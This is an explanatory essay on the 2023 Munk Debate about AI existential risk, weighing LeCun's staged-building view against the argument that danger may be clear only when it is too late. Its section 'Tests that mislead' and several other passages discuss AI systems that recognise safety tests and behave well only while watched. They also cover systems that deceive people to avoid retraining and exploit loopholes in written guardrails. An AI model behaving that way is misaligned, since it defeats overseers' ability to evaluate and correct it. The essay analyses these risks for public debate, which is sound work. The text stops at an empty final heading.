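# The "too late once it's obvious" reply to Yann LeCun at the 2023 Munk Debate

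## What did the two sides say about when safety work should start?

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Four scientists debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Much of the disagreement concerned timing. LeCun held that engineers can make AI safe step by step as they build it, the way they made aircraft safe. The reply to LeCun is that the danger from AI may become obvious only when nobody can correct it any more. The phrase "too late once it's obvious" is a paraphrase of this argument, not a quotation from any of the four.

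Bengio and LeCun are old colleagues who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2023, according to Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Mitchell is a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who works on complex systems and cognitive science. Tegmark is a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT. The event listing, Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also describes Tegmark as president of the Future of Life Institute and as a leader, with Elon Musk, of that year's open letter calling for a moratorium on large AI models.

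Rudyard Griffiths, chair of the Munk Debates, moderated. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

### What the words meant

Griffiths used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential threat as a danger of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the debaters considered a disaster that killed one percent of humanity, which would be a catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. The definition can also apply when nobody dies. Bengio's opening included the case in which people survive but permanently lose their say over their own future.

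Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Tegmark's examples on stage included persuading and hiring people, starting companies, building robots and doing scientific research, including the research that produces better AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their interests. It can begin without a machine disobeying, as in Tegmark's description of companies, armies and governments that hand one decision after another to AI because rivals who do so beat those who don't.

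### LeCun: make the weak system safe, then build a stronger one

In the days before the debate, LeCun twice argued that nobody can yet say how to make a machine with human-level intelligence safe, because nobody has invented its architecture. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he told a Meta event in Paris that asking people to discuss AI safety now was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. He repeated the comparison and called AI safety "just another engineering problem" in one of the interviews that Griffiths recorded with all four speakers shortly before they went on stage, published by the Canadian news site The Hub (2023).

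The comparison implies that safety engineers have nothing to work on until a machine is invented, and that their work succeeds once it exists. Engineers spent enormous effort on the turbojet, and people now cross oceans in it without worrying. LeCun told Griffiths to expect the AI version to be a "difficult, arduous engineering project".

LeCun described an approach that we can call staged building. Builders would start with a system that has the right kind of abilities but is far less intelligent than a person. At the debate, he put the starting point at about the intelligence of a mouse. The builders would keep the system in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they can watch it and switch it off. Once it behaved properly, they would build a somewhat smarter one, get that to behave, and continue with smarter systems.

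LeCun's position depends on progress being gradual. He told Griffiths that superhuman AI would not simply "emerge". People would have to build it deliberately, and no one would switch on a machine one day and find that it had surpassed human intelligence. In Paris, more than a week before the debate, he had called the idea of stumbling into an AI that escapes control before anyone realises it "just preposterous", which is a direct denial of "too late once it's obvious".

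LeCun also described a design, "objective-driven AI," that would act only to satisfy objectives its designers give it, within safety constraints they hard-wire. He argued that such a machine would have no wish to dominate anyone, since that wish does not come with intelligence. It evolved in social species such as baboons, he said, and orangutans lack it. He conceded to Griffiths that no one had built the design, "So we don't know if it works." He called the chatbots of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years.

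LeCun held that serious safety work should start once a credible design exists and continue at every stage after that. If the work failed, he added, developers would simply not build the system. *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023), a commentary by an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, puts LeCun's estimate for human-level AI at perhaps 5 to 20 years, by some route other than chatbots. Starting safety work late is a concern if human-level AI could arrive that soon, because the outcome then depends on how quickly the work can be done.

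### Mitchell denied the premise

Mitchell, who was on LeCun's side in the debate, argued that superhuman AI was not a foreseeable prospect, so no one had a reason to schedule safety work on it. This differed from LeCun's argument that such work could wait until engineers had something to work on. In the closing statement, as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell warned against "extrapolating to unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI."

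Mitchell gave several reasons for this view. Language models learn passively from text, Mitchell told Griffiths, while people learn by acting on the world from infancy, and much of what they learn is never written down. Mitchell also argued that present systems have no desires or agency and that press reports exaggerate their abilities. According to one widely repeated story, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, hired a human worker and lied to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. According to Mitchell, who had looked into the story, a person had guided the model with prompts, suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in. On stage, Mitchell added that AI researchers had predicted superhuman machines since the 1950s and had been wrong each time.

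Mitchell wanted work on AI's harms to start immediately, focusing on disinformation, bias and lost jobs, and thought talk of extinction drew attention away from them. When asked about regulation before the debate, Mitchell was optimistic that governments would manage it.

Evidence that superhuman AI is near would count heavily against Mitchell's argument but little against LeCun's, since he already thought it might be near. Answering LeCun requires showing that building AI in stages can fail.

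### Three replies

Tegmark opened the debate by attacking the approach to AI safety that LeCun had described in a tweet, apparently the one quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In that tweet, LeCun wrote that AI would become safe as cars and aeroplanes had, through "a process of iterative refinement", and that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". He added that until someone had a half-credible design, the whole discussion was like debating the sex of angels.

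Tegmark objected that iterative refinement works for weaker technologies but fails for one this powerful. He said that a technology's "blast radius" grows with its power, from the rock to the bomb to nuclear and biological weapons. Refinement requires learning from failures, and people can learn from a failure only if they survive it with the means to try again. After an airliner crashes, investigators can find the fault and the industry can fix it in other airliners, but an existential disaster by definition leaves no chance to try again.

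LeCun could partly agree with Tegmark's objection, since he accepts in the tweet that refinement involves accidents. They disagree about how bad the worst accident could be. Building in stages is meant to keep it small, because the early mistakes happen with a mouse-level system in a sandbox. Tegmark's objection rules out trial and error on a system that is already superhuman. It counts against LeCun's staged proposal only if lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, or if builders may not notice how far they have come. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised the second worry in a 2017 essay.

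Bengio replied in the rebuttals. LeCun had just said that nobody could disprove the doomsday scenarios but that the risk was negligible, because people build AI progressively. Bengio took up the old example of a teapot orbiting among the planets, which nobody can disprove either. He said there is no evidence for the teapot, but there is plenty of evidence that AI systems keep getting more intelligent. He added that LeCun's own proposals for making AI safe meant "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed."

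This is a good argument for the motion, because anyone who offers a safeguard has conceded that there is a hazard. Byrnes explains the confusion with an analogy to city fires. An outsider can say that fires hardly ever spread through a modern city, while the fire chief, whose work prevents this, thinks about spreading fires all the time. LeCun was saying there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would deal with it.

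The rebuttal doesn't settle the question of timing, because LeCun could accept that a problem exists and still hold that the right time to fix it is once there is a machine to work on. Bengio answered that point better in the interview before the debate. Asked how soon superhuman AI might arrive, he said he did not know, but that even 20 years would be worrying "because it's going to take time", and he pointed to the decades that countries had spent doing little about climate change. This is an argument from lead time, the time needed to develop safety methods and put them into effect. If the lead time is long, work has to start early whatever the forecast. The turbojet comparison doesn't account for this. If safety engineering for jets had taken ten years longer, people would have flown in them ten years later, because no one had to board one in the meantime. Bengio feared that AI would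 arrive whether or not the safety methods were ready.

During the open discussion, one speaker compared the dispute to a boat heading for what may be a waterfall. Bengio worries about what lies ahead, Mitchell doubts that there is a waterfall, and the third position is that the crew can find a solution when they get closer. The speaker is unnamed in Video Highlight's summary but was probably Tegmark, because the passage then turns to the false safety assurances of biotech and tobacco companies, a comparison Tegmark had also made to Griffiths. If so, "when we get closer" is an opponent's version of LeCun's view and not something LeCun said.

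The waterfall analogy is a caricature of LeCun's position, fairly accurate about the timing but unfair about the method. He proposed building AI in stages, with checks along the way and the option of stopping, whereas the crew in the analogy simply drifts. Those checks help if developers can still stop when warning signs appear. If they lose that ability before the danger becomes visible, careful developers end up no better off than careless ones. Neither the turbojet analogy nor the waterfall analogy can show which of these situations applies to AI.

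### The vote

Before the opening statements, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, provisionally called it a draw and promised to email ticket-holders a ballot. The final count was 64% for and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

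The result is weak evidence that people changed their minds. The people who voted in the hall were not necessarily the same people who answered the email, and von Wendt notes that outsiders don't know how many answered. If nobody changed their mind, but 70% of the motion's opponents and only 61% of its supporters returned the ballot, the count would still be 64 to 36. Chance could also explain the result, since a random sample of 500 replies would have a margin of error of about four points either way.

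The organisers said in a notice (Munk Debates, 2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The figures don't show that, because three points is the net movement. It would be the same if 3% switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and nobody switched back, or if 20% switched to one side and 17% to the other.

The audience voted on the motion, which the two sides interpreted differently. Tegmark said his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Someone who put the danger at one in a thousand could reasonably have voted either way, as could someone who agreed with LeCun about building in stages but wanted safety work to start immediately.

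## Why might the danger become clear only when it is too late?

Someone who likes LeCun's plan to build AI in stages can still expect it to fail, and "too late once it's obvious" combines three separate reasons why it might. People may never agree that a given sign means danger is near. They may agree, but too late to finish the necessary work. Or the tests that builders run at each stage may give good results for unsafe systems. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and LeCun's assurance that progress will be gradual addresses some of them better than others.

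### No agreed signal

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that no sign will settle when to begin safety work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far off for safety work to be useful yet and proposed to begin later. He asked what event would convince them that it was time, and argued that nothing short of AGI itself would.

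On his account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. The alarm is weak evidence of a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

He drew this from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

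A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a 2021 reply to Yudkowsky by Katja Grace, quoted the original paper's analysis of those groups. If each student had behaved as people did alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been less than 2% (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so over 98% of groups should have produced a report. Only 38% did, and just one of the 24 students spoke up in the first four minutes. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

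Yudkowsky thinks people are afraid of looking panicky, so each tries to seem calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. Grace says Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. If embarrassment is the cause, many AI researchers are privately worried and mainly need permission to say so. But permission won't help if they are reading safety into each other's calm, because then they are sincerely unworried.

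The essay also cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that experts who can't yet see how to do something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is weak evidence of how long it will take.

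He picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. They do show that people working on a problem can fail to see the solution coming. Fermi did catch up, and he knew how to build his reactor three months before it ran, while most of the world learned about nuclear weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. That is somewhat reassuring for LeCun, who expects builders to watch their own systems closely, but less so for anyone relying on governments or the public to notice.

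People can also explain away milestones in AI. Some had thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. Yudkowsky wrote that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. He took AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, more seriously because its methods looked more general. But he admitted that anyone could argue that Go had also turned out to be easier than expected.

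Forecasts haven't supplied an agreed signal either. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered hesitantly. He also cites a 2017 survey of 352 researchers, led by Grace. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked about every task, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. One commenter on the essay suggested that part of the gap may come from the first group having just dated a series of ever harder jobs, then choosing a later final date to stay consistent.

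*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt's account of the debate, doesn't report anyone citing Yudkowsky's essay, so the essay's link to the Toronto exchange is only a resemblance. Still, the interviews in The Hub contain a good example of what Yudkowsky described. Bengio said that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had led him to think seriously about the danger, and noted that the recent advances had come from more computing power and data, without new science. LeCun, like Bengio a pioneer of deep learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the same systems, calling the progress "not particularly surprising" to researchers.

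But the essay is about recognising that AGI is near, which is different from seeing the danger only after control is lost. Everyone could agree that AGI was two years away and still disagree about whether it was dangerous. People could also never agree about AGI and still notice a particular system misbehaving and switch it off. Getting from "no agreed signal" to "too late" requires the further assumption that people won't act on the danger until they agree that it is close.

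### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021), who works at the research group AI Impacts, rejects that added premise. She accepts that shame about looking afraid makes people less cautious than they should be, but she doesn't think it keeps them from acting until an alarm frees them to, because even fire alarms often fail to do that. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm added, people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people heard an alarm and waited for somebody to tell them what to do.

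Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Her examples include the ozone hole. A few people were worried enough to investigate before 1976, when the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the ozone-depletion hypothesis. Several countries then banned CFCs, the chemicals responsible. Biologists' concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also began with a few people. It led to a conference at Asilomar in California, although other scientists objected until the end.

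A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* replied that Grace had shown only that alarms are rare, and that their rarity is the problem. The commenter argued that without an alarm, people coordinate badly before a disaster, as they did before COVID-19, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl meltdown, and as they still do on global warming.

Both lists are selective, since concern grew fast enough in Grace's favourable cases and too slowly in the commenter's. Neither shows how fast concern about AI would grow, or how fast it would have to. I find Grace more convincing on how people come to worry, since concern can clearly grow gradually. But it could still grow too slowly, and she says herself that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

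Her most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must do when it rings. Because there is no fire yet, that person has no reason to worry about looking scared. Developers or governments could likewise decide in advance which results would halt work on an AI system. LeCun's stages would need rules like this, because otherwise builders would be deciding whether to stop when stopping was most expensive and embarrassing.

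### Lead time

A signal that everybody accepts can still come too late. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if people learned that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start thinking about it right away. Anyone who preferred to wait ought to have a schedule showing when each part of the work could safely begin.

Such a schedule depends on three lengths of time. Let W be the warning period, from a warning that people accept to the point at which they could lose control. Let R be the reaction time, which is how long they take to decide on a response and organise it. Let S be the time needed to develop safety methods and put them into effect. Waiting for the warning works only if

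W > R + S

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 3 years and S is 10, so people need more than 13 years. With a warning period of 20 years, they finish seven years early. With a warning period of two years, they could lose control before they have organised a response, and 11 years before the methods are ready. To be ready in time, they would have had to begin the ten years of work at least eight years before the warning.

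Bengio's comparison with climate change is mainly about R, the time people take to react. If they took 15 years to react to AI instead of three, even a 20-year warning would leave them five years short. He therefore concludes in The Hub that the work should start now, "whether it's three years or 30 years".

The comparison with climate change is imperfect. People who cut emissions late still reduce the damage, as Bengio noted of climate activists, whereas safety methods developed after a loss of control may be useless. But dealing with climate change means replacing much of the world's energy system, while safety research can begin with some money and a few hundred researchers. Climate change is therefore a better guide to how slowly governments might regulate AI than to how slowly safety research might start.

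In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes also argues for starting early. He points out that the climate would be worse today without investments in renewable energy research made more than 30 years ago. He adds that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He was frustrated that Bengio came close to conceding on stage that AI is worth worrying about only if the danger is less than 20 years away. Bengio had said nearly the opposite in the interview beforehand.

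Reaction time may also grow because people who postpone once tend to postpone again. Yudkowsky saw this among donors to his organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give "next year" a year later. Donations to one small charity are thin evidence about governments and companies, but the habit is familiar.

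The lead-time argument works only if some safety work is possible before anyone has a design for superhuman AI, which LeCun denies with his turbojet comparison. If he were right, starting early would achieve nothing, and a short warning period would instead be a reason to slow AI down. Yudkowsky cited three research agendas as examples of work that people could already do in 2017. He advised anyone who found them all worthless to spend two hours trying to think of something better before concluding that nothing could be done.

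The argument also works only if W, the warning period, is more or less fixed. If all developers can hold back for as long as necessary, as LeCun expects, the warning period lasts as long as the work takes, and the inequality always holds. If rivals would go ahead anyway, as Tegmark feared, one developer's restraint adds little to W.

Nobody knows W in advance, which favours an early start. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that people who want to begin now need to show only a modest chance, say 5%, that AGI will arrive within 20 years, while those who want to wait have to show that the chance is close to zero.

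### Tests that mislead

Both sides of the inequality assume that people can tell when a system is dangerous. LeCun's plan relies on this more than most, since builders move to the next stage whenever a system behaves well. If a system behaves well only while they are testing it, they move on too soon.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers produce 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, and that 95% of the safe ones pass a safety test. The table compares a test that only 20% of the unsafe systems pass with one that 90% pass because they recognise it as a test.

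| | 20% of unsafe systems pass | 90% of unsafe systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 20 | 90 |
| Chance that a system that passed is unsafe | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Share of all systems that fail | 12.5% | 5.5% |

Before the test, any given system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Passing the first test cuts that to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%. Passing the second leaves it at 90 in 945, or about 9.5%, so the builders have learned almost nothing. Another independent test of the same quality would reduce the 2.3% to about 0.5%, but the 9.5% only to about 9.1%. And the tests would hardly be independent, because a system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

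The most worrying part is that builders could not tell from a falling failure rate alone whether their systems had become safer or better at recognising tests. If systems slowly got better at recognising tests, and the share of unsafe ones that pass rose from 20% to 90%, the failure rate would fall from 12.5% to 5.5%. It would fall by the same amount if the test stayed as reliable as before and the share of systems that are unsafe dropped from 10% to about 0.7%.

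Misleading tests threaten staged building even when progress is gradual. A mouse-level system can't recognise a test, so the early results would be trustworthy and the builders would have good reason to rely on their method. The method would later stop working without visibly failing at any stage. Going more slowly would give the builders more test results, but with the same flaw.

Bengio gave Griffiths a reason why an AI might behave this way. Surviving makes almost any goal easier to achieve, he said, so a system with goals may come to protect itself, and to do that it may need "to please us, to fool us". If builders retrain or discard systems that fail tests, a system can protect itself by passing them. Tests can also mislead when the system isn't deceiving anyone. A system in a sandbox with no internet connection, no money and nobody to persuade has few chances to do harm, so its good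 behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do if it had those things.

The argument works only if unsafe systems can tell testing from real use, as researchers have since found some models can, and behave better when they think they are being tested. The builders must also have no good way around the problem, such as inspecting a system's internal workings or hiding the signs that give a test away. Even if, as LeCun would argue, a machine with properly built objectives would have no reason to fool anyone, its builders would still need a way to check that they had built the objectives properly.

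### Which claims need a sudden jump?

In one version of the "too late" reply, the first sign of danger is a superhuman machine that nobody expected. This version requires a sudden jump in capability, so it fails if LeCun is right that AGI is "not going to be an event".

People can lack an agreed signal of danger even without a sudden jump in AI progress. Gradual progress may make agreement harder, because each step is small enough for somebody to call it unimportant. The lead-time problem arises whenever the warning period is shorter than the reaction and development times combined, whether because of a sudden jump or slow institutions. Gradual progress helps with lead time if it gives people an earlier warning that they accept.

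Gradual development helps least with misleading tests. Tests become misleading if systems learn to recognise them before builders learn to detect that recognition, which can happen even when both learn slowly.

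## How do the sceptics answer, and do their answers hold?

### "It's not going to be an event"

In the interview in The Hub before the debate, Griffiths asked LeCun how developers could reach artificial general intelligence "without crossing over it, without the controls that we need". LeCun saw a fallacy in the question and answered that crossing the threshold would not be an event, because people would build up to it in stages. Griffiths later asked him what he would need to see to become concerned. LeCun talked about his disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently begun warning about AI, and named no sign that would worry him.

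That doesn't by itself answer the lead-time argument, because gradual progress can still be too fast. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said developers would begin with something like a rat or a cat, and so would "have some time to figure out how to make those systems safe". He thought even getting onto a good path to human-level AI would take at least five years, and probably longer. But he didn't estimate how long the safety work would take, so he gave no reason to think five years would be enough.

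LeCun gave the same answer in February 2026, after leaving Meta to build his own company. In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he ruled out superintelligent systems within two years, though he also said "We're getting close". He added that no series of tests would show when machines had become more intelligent than people, since machines already beat people at a growing number of narrow tasks. That is plausible, but it makes staged building harder, because builders who can't measure a system's intelligence can't easily tell when it needs stronger safeguards.

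The later stages might also be much faster than the early ones. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio pointed out that an AI only has to match the best AI researchers to speed up progress, even if it lacks other human abilities. Its owner could then run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, and Bengio thought AI might go from human level to far beyond it within months.

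Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is unimpressed by such feedback loops. In a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and have never lost control of the process. Tegmark replied that people were part of all those loops and set their pace. The historical record Ball cites is long, but it doesn't include a technology that could do its own research, so it is weak evidence about one that can.

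Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a better version of LeCun's answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine someone sending a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that followed this instruction too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

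This process would catch a clumsy system, but it could miss one that behaves well because it recognises the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, which they call "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They expect AI to help detect it, and they note that developers can also examine a system's internals, though how much this helps depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpreting it. Developers therefore have to do that work before the ordinary tests stop being reliable.

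Mitchell distrusts tests too, for a different reason. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (2025), a public discussion, Narayanan and Mitchell talked about a "crisis of evaluation". Mitchell said that a chatbot can pass the bar exam without being able to do the other things people expect of a lawyer, and that even ChatGPT's engineers don't fully understand why it behaves as it does. Mitchell was warning against overrating AI's abilities. But if exam results are a poor guide to how well a system will perform at work, safety test results may also be a poor guide to how it will behave there.

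### "We just stop"

LeCun's plan also depends on builders stopping if they can't make a system safe. He told Griffiths they would, and gave two examples from the 1950s. People seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the US government funded Project Orion, a plan for nuclear-powered rockets. According to LeCun, both ended because the risks of radiation and nuclear proliferation were too great. He added that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines, because people won't want them.

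The examples show that people sometimes give up a promising technology. But people knew radiation was dangerous before anyone could sell a nuclear car, and Orion depended on one government, which could end it by withdrawing the money. Bengio and Tegmark worry about a danger that developers may not recognise in time, in a technology that several rivals are building at once.

LeCun's point about incentives works best when a product harms the people who buy it. The AI researcher David Krueger, commenting on von Wendt's account of the debate, called safety from existential threats a common good, which economists expect companies to undersupply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure costs a company $2 billion and prevents an expected $100 billion of damage worldwide, of which $1 billion would fall on the company itself. The measure would prevent damage worth fifty times what it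 costs, but would save the company only half of what it spent, so a company that counted only its own savings would skip it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) likewise argues that leading AI labs are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

Lawsuits can make companies pay for some of that harm, but Ball conceded to Tegmark that they work badly for the largest risks. He said that if an AI company's recklessness led to a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still go mostly uncompensated.

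Tegmark told Griffiths that commercial pressure had already overridden earlier precautions. Researchers had advised against connecting powerful AI to the internet, teaching it to write code or teaching it to manipulate people, and companies had done all three. He wanted AI companies to face something like drug approval, in which a company must persuade independent experts that a medicine is safe before selling it. But his best example partly supports LeCun. He said biologists had decided not to clone people even though there was money in it, which shows that scientists can stop, at least when they agree on a rule that applies to everyone.

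Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies often compete by cutting corners on safety, as they once did in American meatpacking, mining and steamboats. They argue that regulation ends such races by making companies pay for the harm they do. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did better than its more aggressive rivals Cruise and Uber. Three companies are a small sample, though, and a car crash is easy to trace to its cause. They cite social media as a counterexample, where the harm is hard to attribute and regulators have been slow to act. They also acknowledge that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very quickly, though in 2025 they had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks.

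LeCun's favourite comparison, the jet engine, also depends on regulation. When his interviewer pointed this out in 2025, he replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving already needs official approval, while chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. That is reasonable as long as the risk is small. But if regulators require approval only once a risk looks large, they get no early warning of a danger nobody has noticed.

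Ball predicted more narrowly that the leading companies would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government, and would probably call the government themselves. Tegmark agreed that they wouldn't do it knowingly, but he thought the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. He also said that Anthropic was still building AI even though its head, Dario Amodei, had talked about a 15 to 25% chance of disaster.

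I think the "we just stop" answer fails unless developers can coordinate. Bengio similarly writes that if everyone could reliably agree not to run dangerous experiments, the world could manage without solving the problem of controlling AI. LeCun assumes people will have that agreement when they need it.

### Machines with no wish to dominate

LeCun also says the machines won't want power. After comparing baboons and orangutans, he added that even among people, the smartest are generally not the ones who want to lead. He may well be right, but Bengio's argument about self-preservation doesn't depend on a desire to dominate.

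LeCun's proposed design is meant to deal with this too, since the system could pursue its objective only within built-in guardrails. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes predicts that the design would instead produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". He compares such an AI to a high-functioning sociopath, who understands that other people think murder is wrong but isn't motivated by that knowledge. Byrnes expects AI to know the rules without caring about them unless researchers find new technical ideas.

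Bengio explains how guardrails could fail even if the machine always obeys them. If the system can easily achieve its goal while respecting every reasonable reading of its written safety rules, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it will look for a way to achieve the goal that still satisfies the wording of the rules, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes. Suppose a hospital AI must raise the survival rate without harming any patient. It could turn away the sickest people, who would then never become patients. A more capable system can search through more options, so it is more likely to find a loophole that its designers missed.

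In 2025 LeCun conceded much of this. He said that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. Yet he also said an AI was about as likely to do something dangerous as your next jetliner is to blow up. The jetliner estimate rests on decades of flights, and nobody has a comparable record for a still unproven AI design. The guardrails also offer little reassurance about the chatbots companies already sell, which work differently and which LeCun called unsafe in 2023.

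LeCun's fallback was that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people. Byrnes answers that this doesn't help if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is good. Bengio adds that attackers may have the advantage, for instance with a biological weapon that spreads while defenders are still looking for a cure.

### Failed forecasts and missing evidence

Mitchell's case needs a different reply, because she doubts that there will be anything to control. Much of her case rests on the long record of failed predictions. She told Narayanan that in the 1980s people expected "expert systems" to replace doctors and teachers. Engineers interviewed professionals and turned their answers into rules, but much of what a good doctor knows is hard to put into words. Narayanan added that in 2016 Hinton had predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Narayanan thinks researchers too often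 see AI improve on one narrow test and conclude that it will soon take over a whole profession.

This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including sceptical ones. Bengio writes that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, himself included, thought its abilities were decades away. Past failures also leave a non-negligible chance that the next prediction will be right. LeCun counts four or five waves of false optimism in 70 years. A simple rule puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1/(n + 2), which is one in seven after five failures. The rule is crude, and the waves weren't identical trials.

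Byrnes makes the same point without the arithmetic. He agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but thinks nobody should be 99% sure that dangerous AI is more than 30 years away. He notes that 30 years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure corner of AI and people bragged about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. If Mitchell thinks AI needs a better grasp of cause and effect, or of everyday physics, researchers are working on both.

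Mitchell also asks for evidence, which Byrnes takes to mean a mathematical model that data have already confirmed. He replies with a thought experiment in which astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year. Nobody could produce a tested model of the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, yet it would be silly to call the chance negligible. This answers the demand for a tested model but not the demand for evidence, because everyone in the story can see the fleet, and Mitchell's complaint is that with AI there is nothing comparable to see.

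Narayanan and Kapoor put the complaint more carefully. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor give much less weight to probabilities of AI disaster, because these are based on neither similar past events nor a precise model.

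Estimates of the risk vary widely. When asked, Ball put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stayed unregulated. They were answering somewhat different questions, but the difference is too small to explain a 9,000-fold gap, and Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He thinks the result deserves attention but isn't enough by itself to set policy.

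False alarms can do harm too. Parents who believed the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism left their children unprotected. Mitchell worried that talk of extinction could distort how people think about AI, deprive them of some of its benefits, and distract them from the harm it already does. Byrnes replies that by this logic, concern about climate change distracts from obesity. He also points out that the argument assumes the extinction risk is tiny, which is what the debate was about.

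### Who has to prove what?

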